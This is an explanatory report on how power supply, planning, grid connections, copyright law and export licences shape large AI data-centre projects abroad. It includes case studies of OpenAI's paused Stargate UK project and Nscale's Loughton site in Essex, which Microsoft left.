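# Building large AI data centres abroad: how national rules decide which projects go ahead

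## What a large AI data centre needs, and who can stop it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. The site also contains the servers that house the chips, the network that connects them and the equipment that cools them. The industry measures a site's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power plant.

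Companies that build AI models, and the cloud companies that rent them computing capacity, want such sites in many countries. Each site abroad needs the consent of local planners, a grid operator and sometimes the host country's security and data regulators. It may also need the consent of the United States government, which controls exports of AI chips. Any of these bodies can delay or stop a project.

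### Chips and megawatts

An Nvidia Blackwell GPU draws about 2 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server and network. OpenAI named two sizes for Stargate UK, its paused project in north-east England. At 2 kW per GPU, the 8,000-GPU version would need about 16 megawatts (MW) and the 31,000-GPU version about 62 MW. One gigawatt would power about 500,000 GPUs.

Published specifications support this. Nvidia says its GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell rack, holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. The server maker Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled and 18 kW of air-cooled equipment in its version of the rack, or 1.9 kW per GPU. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put the same GPU at 1.4 kW alone and 2.12 kW all-in. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene,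 Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 slightly older Blackwell chips on a little over 200 MW in December 2025, or about 2 kW per chip.

The rule does not hold for Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin. Nvidia allots up to 227 kW to a rack of 72 GPUs, or 3.2 kW per GPU, in the overview of its MaxLPS power-management system. A different layout in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* comes to about 3.5 kW per GPU. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fit 1,152 GPUs into 5 MW, or 4.3 kW per GPU, probably because the 5 MW also has to power the cooling and the wider network. A site with a given power supply therefore holds over a third fewer Rubin GPUs than Blackwell ones, though each Rubin GPU does more work.

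Cooling and other overheads add to the power that the computing equipment needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume an extra 15% for a site in the United States. In a worked example of a 100 MW site, Nvidia sets aside 20 MW for overheads, which adds 25% to the equipment's 80 MW load.

| GPUs | Blackwell, at 2 kW each | Blackwell with cooling and overheads | Vera Rubin, before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
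| 8,000 | 16 MW | 18–20 MW | about 25 MW |
| 31,000 | 62 MW | 71–78 MW | about 98 MW |
| 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 1,150–1,250 MW | about 1,580 MW |

These figures are all planning maximums, and actual loads are lower much of the time. Nvidia advertises that operators who manage the unused power can run up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power. Any chip count estimated from a site's megawatts is therefore rough.

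### Where the world's AI compute is

Compute, the processing capacity that AI models depend on, is very unevenly spread. According to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of trackers from the independent research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release. China has a larger share of the world's chips, about 18%, but its chips are weaker.

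The estimate rests mainly on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. An older method counts known clusters of chips. Epoch AI used it to estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the coverage of the cluster data at only 10–20% of the world total, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part as a lower bound. The two methods are quite different but give similar figures for the American share, which is some reason to trust it.

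The Chinese share is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (Nvidia's 2022 chip) in computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI based the range on two estimates, one from allegations of diverted chips and the other from evidence of resale inside China, which overlap substantially.

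Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. In June 2026 they found no major AI site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

The world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that a fixed-size project's share of it soon shrinks. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The 31,000 GPUs in the larger version of Stargate UK amount to less than 1% of that, even if each counts as four H100s.

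These shares count chips by where they are located, so chips in an Amazon data centre in Germany count towards Germany's share even though an American company owns them. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Training, inference and the reasons to build abroad

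Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Training uses thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months, and the chips constantly exchange results. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025) lists the requirements as high-bandwidth memory, fast links between chips, and regular saving of progress so that a failure does not ruin the run. The chips have to be close together, but the site can be remote if it has enough power, because no user is waiting for an answer. Inference consists of many small jobs, which an operator can spread over many sites, including some near users.

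Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that the time a request takes to travel to a distant data centre and back hardly matters for most AI use today, though driverless cars, industrial robots and live translation could change that. For now, law is a stronger reason than distance to run inference in a particular country, because many states require certain data to stay inside their borders. Copyright law can also keep training out of a country if it makes training on local material risky.

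Training and inference can use the same hardware. In its planning advice, Nvidia assumes that a site's mix of work will change over time, and an operator can use GPUs bought for inference for training, within the limits of the network between them. A government that approves an "inference" site has not ruled out training there unless it prohibited training in the conditions of approval.

Power is the reason companies give most often for looking abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI data centres will draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. The whole American grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity and has grown slowly for two decades. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded that if those trends continued, most new AI capacity would have to be built outside the United States. It suggested that American officials might then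 reserve domestic power for training and let inference go abroad. The customs figures do not show this happening yet.

One explanation is the cost of delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. In the American case, the site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million for doubling the price of electricity and $338 million for losing typical state tax breaks. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour add little to the site's value. Land matters mainly if it comes with a power connection.

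The model should be used with some caution. It assumes that the operator can rent out 70% of its capacity at a good price, and in a weaker market the electricity bill would matter more. The model's makers call their conclusions tentative, and they also advocate a coalition of democracies that builds faster.

A company might accept a country where building is slower if it can earn more there. In the study, a 5% rise in revenue lifts the value of the site by about 8.5%, while the best-placed country, the United Arab Emirates, beats the United States by only 3.5%. If a bank or a ministry will buy only from a site inside its own borders, that contract can make up for a long delay. Public money can too. India's twenty-year tax holiday for data-centre operators could be worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible 100 MW site, about as much as a year's head start. Governments offer such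 terms partly because they want "sovereign compute", by which some mean capacity under their jurisdiction and others mean capacity under their control.

### The authorities a project must satisfy

In most countries, a developer first needs planning permission from a local council, a regional authority or a minister, who can refuse it or attach conditions on noise, height, water or backup generators. An environmental regulator usually rules separately on emissions, which matters most where the developer wants its own gas turbines. Some governments issue permits quickly. The Abilene site received its first turbine permit within two weeks of the application, and France has cleared the land permits for twelve sites in advance. Others stop approving data centres altogether (a moratorium), either by formal decision or in practice. Domestic projects need the same approvals and can also be blocked.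 Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres, most of which would be American-owned.

The grid operator controls the connection, meaning the contract and the physical link that let a site draw a stated amount of power from a stated date. An operator can refuse outright, but often it offers a date, and a late enough date has the same effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected the waits for new data centres from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and local reporting:

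| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| Malaysia | under 3 years |
| United States as a whole | 1–3 years |

Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, which accounts for part of the delay. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), an article on an IEA study, calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck. Developers can generate power on site while they wait for a grid connection, though in the United States this takes one to two years to arrange. On-site power also costs more than grid power, works poorly at gigawatt scale and sends the developer back to the environmental regulator. Officials in the Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects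 first, which most states cannot do. Foreign and domestic developers face the same queue, as the wait in northern Virginia shows.

Foreign-investment and security review is narrower. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and its counterparts in Europe, Australia, Canada and Japan examine purchases by foreigners that might harm national security. They can block a deal, or allow it on conditions about who owns the site, who runs it and whose equipment it uses. A domestic company building with domestic money normally escapes this review, but may face it if it brings in a foreign partner.

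Data-residency rules require that certain data, such as health records or government files, stay in the country. They seldom give a regulator any say over the construction of a data centre, but the regulator can stop a hospital from sending its records to a site abroad or a foreign company from taking data out of the country. The rules give companies a reason to build locally, and they shrink the market for any site meant to serve neighbouring countries. As Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, a campus in the Gulf does nothing to satisfy another country's data law. Domestic companies must follow the rules too, though those whose servers are all in the country already comply.

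The export licence is the only one of these consents that comes from outside the host country. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* recounts how the United States has, since 2022, limited sales of top-end AI chips to China and other states it regards as a security concern. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, since dropped, would have made other countries' access depend partly on their security relationship with the United States. Where a licence is required, American officials can withhold the chips, limit their number or set terms for their use, as they have with the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A data centre in Texas needs no such licence, but one outside the United States might, depending on the rules at the time, even if its owner, funding and customers are all local.

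### From announcement to operation

Projects pass through eight stages, and outsiders can check most of them against some kind of record.

| Stage | What has happened | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A company or government has named a place, a size or a sum | A press release or speech |
| Memorandum | The parties have signed a statement of intent, usually non-binding | The text, or a description of its terms |
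| Control of a site | The developer owns or leases the land, or holds an option on it | A land registry entry or company filing |
| Planning permission | The authority has approved a particular building | A decision notice |
| Grid contract | The operator has promised an amount of power from a date | A connection agreement |
| Chip licence | The exporting state has allowed the shipment, or requires no licence | A licence, or the rule that exempts the buyer |
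| Construction | Work has begun on the ground | Satellite images, building permits |
| Operation | Chips are running | Power draw, paying users |

The order of these stages varies. At the campus Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, construction and air-quality permitting happened at the same time, and nearly 500 MW was online within eighteen months. The chip licence can come late in the process because the chips also arrive late. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits, as well as company disclosures, to date the progress of large American sites, so the evidence for the last two stages does not come only from developers.

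Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from what they call project approval, when a developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power and can begin to build, to the first running chips. Their estimates are 22 months in the Emirates (before any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the stages before approval and the further year or so that a 100 MW site needs to reach full capacity. The starting point makes a large difference. They contrast Abilene, which had its first 147 MW energised in thirteen months, with a 100 MW site in Mumbai that took the American company Colt six years, but the Mumbai count begins with the purchase of the land.

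A project in the first two stages has cost its backers very little, however much they announced. The announced sum is often the price of the whole campus if every phase goes ahead, and most of it pays for chips, which typically arrive at the end of construction. A developer can buy land, win permission, pour foundations and still abandon the project having spent only a small part of that sum. If the money is borrowed, lenders will usually first want an anchor customer, a large customer whose contract makes the data centre worth financing. If that customer hesitates, the project can stall even with every permit in place.

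Many early plans for data centres are tentative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data-centre requests for grid power are dropped once developers have to pay. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started building. World totals should be read with the same caution, because the IEA study counts its 93 large AI sites, about 50 GW in all, at their projected capacity.

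Developers have an interest in choosing the mildest word for a project that has stopped. A project is paused if work has stopped or never started, but the developer keeps the land, the permission and the place in the grid queue that it would need to go ahead. It is abandoned if the developer has given those up by withdrawing the application, selling the site or letting the contracts lapse. A pause can turn into abandonment without an announcement, because permissions and grid offers expire. A project has moved if its customer or its order of chips has gone to another site. A new data centre elsewhere does not prove a move, because the large companies are always building several at once. A redesigned project stays on the same site but changes its size, power supply, cooling or ownership, often because an authority would not accept the first version.

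## OpenAI's paused project in north-east England

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a British project called Stargate UK on 16 September 2025 and paused it on 9 April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. In the seven months between, nobody applied for planning permission or started building, so planners had no application to refuse. If national rules stopped the project, they did so through the costs and legal risks that OpenAI expected to face.

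### The announcement

Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out the capacity, would provide the sites. Nvidia would supply the GPUs, and OpenAI would be the customer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the purpose is to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain for uses "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance, research and national security. This is sovereign compute in the weaker sense, because British courts and regulators would have authority over the sites, but the models and chips would be American. In the announcement, OpenAI named no customers for these uses. It mentioned NatWest, Virgin Atlantic and Oxford University only as existing users of its technology.

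OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first three months of 2026, with "the potential to scale to 31,000" over time. Offtake means taking and paying for what a facility produces, in this case computing time. Because OpenAI had said only that it would explore this, it could take none and still keep its word. It did not announce a signed contract with a minimum payment. Later accounts used firmer wording. The Next Web, in *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), wrote that the project had "promised" up to 8,000 GPUs by early 2026.

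Stargate UK was backed only by an announcement and a July 2025 memorandum with the government on using AI in public services and developing British AI capacity. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that OpenAI labelled its commitments in the memorandum non-binding.

Press reports also gave the wrong cost for the project. TechRadar's article was headlined *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, explains that £31 billion was the combined total that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced alongside a technology agreement between the UK and US governments. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of that. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UK did not give a cost.

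The companies made these announcements around President Trump's state visit to Britain. A state visit gives everyone involved a deadline for announcements, which may be why the companies made a project public at such an early stage.

### Cobalt Park and the AI Growth Zone

OpenAI expected to use "a number of sites" but named only one, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, near Newcastle. According to Computer Weekly, the park already had about 35 MW of data-centre capacity. The first 8,000 GPUs would have needed more than half of that, and the full 31,000 about twice the site's total capacity. The full deployment therefore depended on new buildings and a bigger power supply, at Cobalt Park or elsewhere.

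The date of early 2026 is harder to make sense of. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 34 months for a British site, but OpenAI allowed itself between three and a half and six and a half months from a press release. Nscale could have met that date only by putting the GPUs into existing halls. It might not have needed planning permission for this, so the lack of an application does not prove that the first 8,000 GPUs were never a serious plan. But there was no sign of them by the end of the quarter on 31 March, and the pause came nine days later.

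Cobalt Park was part of the government's new AI Growth Zone in the north-east, along with a much larger site up the coast at Blyth in Northumberland. AI Growth Zones are areas that the British government designates to speed up the building of data centres and attract private money, according to the OECD's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). Designation does not itself grant planning permission or supply power, but it brings government help in getting both. Ministers justified the programme on security as well as economic grounds, arguing in the UK Government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* that data centres at home are essential for protecting sensitive data. By January 2026 there were five zones, for which the government reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*.

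*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that ten large data centres in the north-east had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the zone was designated, and that no others were planned. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the programme and advised on the campaign group's investigation that produced these findings. If this account is right, the official list of buildings planned for the zone included no new one for Stargate UK, although ministers and OpenAI were presenting the project as part of the zone.

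### The pause

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said in a statement to journalists that it saw "huge potential" in Britain. It said it would continue to explore Stargate UK and "move forward when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported the statement and added that the company was reining in its spending plans before selling shares to the public, a reason OpenAI had not given.

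OpenAI did not specify what electricity price or change in the law would restart the project, so its statement commits it to very little. It also used the word "explore" in the statement, as it had in September.

OpenAI's project was "paused" only in a loose sense, because the company had no planning permission and its announcement mentioned no land or grid contract. In practice, it had stopped discussing a purchase. Stopping cost it almost nothing, but it would have to start almost from the beginning if it resumed.

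### The price of electricity

British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world. The Next Web puts them at roughly four times those in the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The British government's international comparison for 2023 gives almost the same ratio with the United States, with prices of about 25.9p per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in Britain and 6.5p in America.

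A 60 MW site, about the size of the larger version of Stargate UK excluding cooling, would use 525,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year at constant full load. At the 2023 average electricity prices, the annual bills would be as follows.

| | Price per MWh | Yearly bill for 60 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £259 | £136 million |
| Britain, with the growth-zone discount | £245 | £129 million |
| United States | £65 | £34 million |

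The difference between Britain and the United States is about £100 million a year, and would be similar for the Nordic countries based on the ratio The Next Web gives. The real difference would probably be smaller, because data centres do not run at full load all year and a customer this large can usually negotiate a price below the industrial average. At 70% load, the difference would be about £71 million.

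Britain's electricity prices are high partly because gas-fired power stations often set the wholesale price, and partly because bills include large network charges and levies. Britain also has a single national wholesale price, so a data centre in Tyneside pays the same wholesale price as one in London, even on windy days when the grid cannot carry all of Scotland's wind power south and the system operator pays wind farms to switch off. Ministers considered regional prices and rejected them in July 2025.

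In November 2025 the government instead announced discounts for data centres in some growth zones, reasoning that these sites would use power that the grid could not move elsewhere. The maximum discount was £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the north-east. For a 60 MW site in the north-east, £14 per MWh comes to about £7 million a year, or 7% of the gap with the United States. The government had promised manufacturers a bigger reduction of up to £40 per MWh from 2027, but even that would have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

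The extra cost of electricity is real, and the government had not offered to remove much of it, but it may not be enough to stop a project. In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of electricity lowers the value of a 100 MW American site by $441 million. Paying four times the American price would add that increase three times over, lowering the site's value by about $1.3 billion, or 13%. The model is more sensitive to revenue, so the site could recover that loss if customers paid roughly 8% more for computing inside Britain. This is a rough extension of the model, but it suggests that the price of power is decisive only if few customers will pay extra for a British location.

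Another Nscale project supports this. According to The Next Web, Nscale is going ahead with BT, the British telecoms company, and Nvidia on up to 14 MW of sovereign AI capacity at three existing BT sites. The full 14 MW would power between 5,600 and 7,000 Blackwell GPUs, depending on whether the figure includes cooling. The Next Web calls the project a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised, which is true of the 31,000-GPU version, but it is not far short of the 8,000 GPUs that OpenAI had talked of taking first. British electricity prices have not stopped a project of about that size in buildings that already have power.

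The timing also casts doubt on energy costs as the explanation. British power was already far more expensive than American power when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025, so the company would have known about the gap. However, Computer Weekly describes OpenAI as concerned about rising costs, and a further rise could have changed the decision if it was a close one.

### Copyright and a site for running models

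OpenAI mentioned "regulation" in its statement without saying which rules it meant. Computer Weekly and The Next Web both took it to mean mainly the rules on copyright and AI training, which the British government had been arguing over for more than a year.

To train a model, a developer downloads copies of text or images and stores them while the training program works through them. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the United Kingdom needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The Act's exception for computer analysis of texts and data covers only non-commercial research, so a company has to obtain licences. In December 2024 the government proposed extending the exception to companies, but not for works whose owners had opted out.

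Musicians, writers and film-makers objected, including Elton John and Dua Lipa. They argued that an opt-out is nearly useless to someone whose work circulates online in thousands of copies, and that the change would give away their work to firms whose products compete with it. AI companies answered that without an exception, developers would train in countries with looser rules, so Britain would lose the investment and its artists would still not be paid. In late March 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's pause, the government adopted what Computer Weekly calls a holding position, which kept copyrighted works closed to free use in AI training.

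That decision left the 1988 Act unchanged, so a licence is still required unless Parliament changes the law. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, complained that ministers had again "ducked" the question and left everyone uncertain. He wanted a general AI bill but did not expect one in the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws, on 13 May.

The substance of the British copyright dispute does not support the regulatory explanation, although the closeness of the two dates does. The dispute is about training models, and OpenAI had announced Stargate UK as a place to run them. Copyright is territorial, so a company that trains a model in Texas answers to American rather than British law for the copies it makes there.

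The High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows why the location of training matters. Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying millions of its photographs. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into Britain by offering it to users there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in November 2025. She found that training on the pictures had shaped the model's weights (the numbers it uses to produce an output), but that the weights did not store or reproduce the pictures, so the model was not a copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about its watermarks appearing in some generated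 images.

On this reasoning, OpenAI could train a model abroad, load it onto GPUs in Cobalt Park and run it there without the weights infringing British copyright, and the March decision did not change this.

OpenAI might still have had some grounds for concern. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies, so OpenAI could not treat the point as settled in April 2026. If a higher court sided with Getty, merely holding a model on British servers could become risky. A chatbot also makes copies of news articles when it looks them up to answer a question, and if it does so on British servers, those copies are in Britain. A company renting GPUs for many years may also want the freedom to train models on them later.

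None of these is a strong reason to stop. OpenAI already offers ChatGPT to millions of people in Britain, and if it reproduces a protected song for a user in Leeds, running the server in another country does not remove a claim over that answer. If Getty's argument succeeded on appeal, it could also apply to companies that supply models to British users from servers abroad. Keeping GPUs out of Tyneside avoids only the part of the risk that comes from making or holding copies there. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" to blame regulation when the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched global plans were more likely causes.

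Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, thought the copyright and energy concerns were real but suggested that OpenAI might also be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support. The government's holding position could still change, so lobbying was still worthwhile. TechRadar notes that OpenAI has publicly called for strong AI rules while lobbying to weaken them. This makes McCluggage's suggestion plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

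### Spending before a share listing

A company preparing to sell shares has to show investors what it has committed to spend. Under the Stargate UK plan, Nscale would have provided the capacity, so OpenAI's commitment would have been a long rental contract, which investors would treat as a fixed cost. Bloomberg reported as fact that OpenAI was restraining its spending. McCluggage told Computer Weekly that the pause was "prudent positioning" before a multibillion-pound bet, and pointed to reports of delays and disagreements at similar projects in the United States.

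British law cannot explain OpenAI's troubles in the United States, where power is cheap and British copyright law does not apply. If OpenAI was slowing down there too, at least part of the cause was its own finances or the supply of chips and money. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and most of the evidence comes from the timing of events.

The financial explanation also fits with the energy one. A company that needs to cut back will look first at projects with high running costs and no signed contracts, such as Stargate UK. OpenAI may have chosen this project because of British electricity prices, even if they were not the reason it needed to make cuts.

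### What the Guardian found

On 3 July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site for the project before announcing it. The newspaper also found no record of OpenAI or Nscale meeting the local authorities.

The missing records are limited evidence, because public bodies keep records of their own meetings and would not know about a conversation between Nscale and a private landlord. OpenAI's absence also means less than Nscale's, since a large customer may leave the choice of site to its developer. But Nscale would have needed the council's permission for any new building, and a developer that intends to build normally talks to the planners well before it applies. The lack of contact suggests that the expansion to 31,000 GPUs was still only an idea. It also makes the reasons OpenAI gave in April harder to accept as a full account, since the project had already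 been stalled for months when the government made its copyright decision.

EuropeanPowell reports that there is also no record of contact between the north-eastern authorities and ministers or top officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology before the designation, apart from the formal applications for growth-zone status. Its source is *Zoned Out*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. *Zoned Out* puts businesses at 79% of the organisations in ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026.

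The Guardian also found that £20 billion of the up to £30 billion in investment that the government had promoted for the north-east zone was hypothetical. The American investment firm Blackstone had pledged the other £10 billion for the Blyth site in 2024, a year before the zone existed. When Spotlight on Corruption asked about the £20 billion under freedom of information law, the department said it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. This means officials started from the power available and worked out the cost of filling the site with data centres, so a larger grid connection would produce a higher estimate even if no customers had signed.

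The department acknowledged that the promised 5,000 jobs were an estimate by the data centres' developer. A minister later said that 1,200 of the 1,600 direct jobs would be in construction, which leaves about 400 permanent jobs, or 40 for each of the ten buildings.

These figures show that the government had no independent check on Stargate UK, but not that ministers knew the project was unlikely to happen. When the Guardian asked about companies' pledges for an earlier investigation, the department said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". That investigation concerned a different Nscale site, at Loughton in Essex, which several reports have since confused with Cobalt Park. Microsoft withdrew from the Loughton site in October 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*).

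### Where the project stands

OpenAI's public position has not changed since April. It says it is still exploring Stargate UK and waiting for better conditions. Kirkwood, writing in October 2026, counts the project among the pledges that companies have abandoned. Nscale has carried on with the BT sites.

The politics around the project have changed since it was announced. Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, indicated before taking office that he would drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism" and enforce regulation more firmly. The technology agreement that accompanied the original announcement soon broke down in a trade dispute. The two governments have partly revived the talks but still disagree about Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety law. The tax is a 2% charge on the British revenues of search engines, social media and online marketplaces.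 Settling both disagreements would not lower the price of electricity or change the law on AI training, so it would not meet the conditions OpenAI set.

One report suggests that OpenAI is still interested in the region. EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* (8 December 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the bidders for a 220-acre site at the former Redcar steelworks, south of Cobalt Park. Amazon is the favourite, and a decision could come in the week of 14 December. The site is expected to have 1.4 GW of power in 2029, about twenty times what the larger version of Stargate UK needed. The article names no source, and OpenAI's bid may not lead to a contract. But a data centre in Redcar would be subject to the same copyright law as one in North Tyneside and would draw power from the same national electricity market. If the report is right, OpenAI is willing to consider building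 in Britain on a much larger scale, at least at the prices it expects by 2029.

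## Microsoft and Nscale in Essex, Portugal and Norway

Nscale announced a data centre at Loughton in Essex, just north-east of London, in September 2025, the same day it announced Stargate UK with OpenAI. Microsoft would be the main customer. Within weeks Microsoft also agreed to take capacity from Nscale at Narvik in northern Norway and Sines in Portugal. In October 2026 Microsoft left the Loughton project but stayed with the other two. Because the developer and the customer are the same in all three countries, comparing these projects is a better guide than most comparisons to how much location matters.

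### Loughton

Nscale pledged £2 billion for a data centre in Loughton and promised 23,040 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs there by early 2027. At 2 kW each, the GPUs would need about 46 MW, within the 50 MW planned for the first stage. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) adds that the company hoped to expand later to 90 MW and 45,000 GPUs. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft had set aside part of its $30 billion (£22 billion) British investment for the project.

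In March 2026 a Guardian reporter, Aisha Down, visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard. This was not surprising, because the site had no planning permission and building could not lawfully begin. Nscale had said that buying the land "confirmed" its investment, but The Next Web reported that the land registry still listed another owner. The registry can take months to record a sale, so Nscale may well have bought it. Nscale had also said that the data centre would be operating by the end of 2026, which was unrealistic. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* puts the building time for a conventional data centre at 24 to 36 months. Nscale owns a maker of prefabricated units, which can arrive within months, but those also need permission and power.

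The Guardian also found that the government had issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

Loughton Town Council asked Nscale that spring for evidence that the site would not strain the local grid or raise residents' bills, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*. Town councils in England comment on planning applications but do not decide them, and Nscale had its permission by July. By then the opening had been delayed by some months, into 2027. Data Centre Review attributes this to planning delays, while Eastern Eye reports that Nscale wanted newer Nvidia chips.

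The power supply was then delayed by years. Nscale had an agreement for a 90 MW connection and expected electricity by the end of 2026. In July, *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the connection would not be ready for the 2027 opening. By early October the date had moved to the 2030s. InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechRadar's, says that UK Power Networks, which runs the local electricity network, told Nscale about the delay.

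On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement. Microsoft confirmed this the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Microsoft said that the decision "relates to a single site" and gave no reason. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributes the exit to the power delay, and the order of events supports this. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that the exit left Loughton without its only publicly announced customer.

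Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and other British sites. It blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and called its relationship with Microsoft strong. It had good reason to reassure people, because it had filed for a New York share listing a month earlier. Ingham reports that the prospectus showed a six-month loss of $1 billion on revenues of $140.6 million. The prospectus also showed agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion up to 2033, which make Nscale's claim about the relationship believable.

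The reference to London is plausible too. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* puts 1.7 GW of the country's 2.4 GW of data centres within 20 miles of the capital, and Loughton is also within that distance.

The alternative power would probably come from gas. In July Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. The cells produce less local air pollution than turbines but still emit carbon dioxide. Three months later Nscale was still "exploring" its options, which was not enough to keep Microsoft. The Loughton project is stalled, but Nscale still has permission to build and says it will.

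### How a large site gets power in Britain

Regulated companies own Britain's electricity networks. Transmission owners own the high-voltage lines, and distribution network operators such as UK Power Networks own the lower-voltage networks that serve most towns. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, balances supply and demand and manages applications to join the transmission network. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approves the rules.

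A developer first applies for a stated amount of power at a particular place. Most apply to the distribution operator, but developers of the largest sites apply for a direct link to the transmission network. Engineers then work out whether the existing cables and transformers could carry the extra load at the busiest hour, on top of the capacity that network companies have already promised to others. A connection to the distribution network may also require upgrades to the transmission lines that feed the area.

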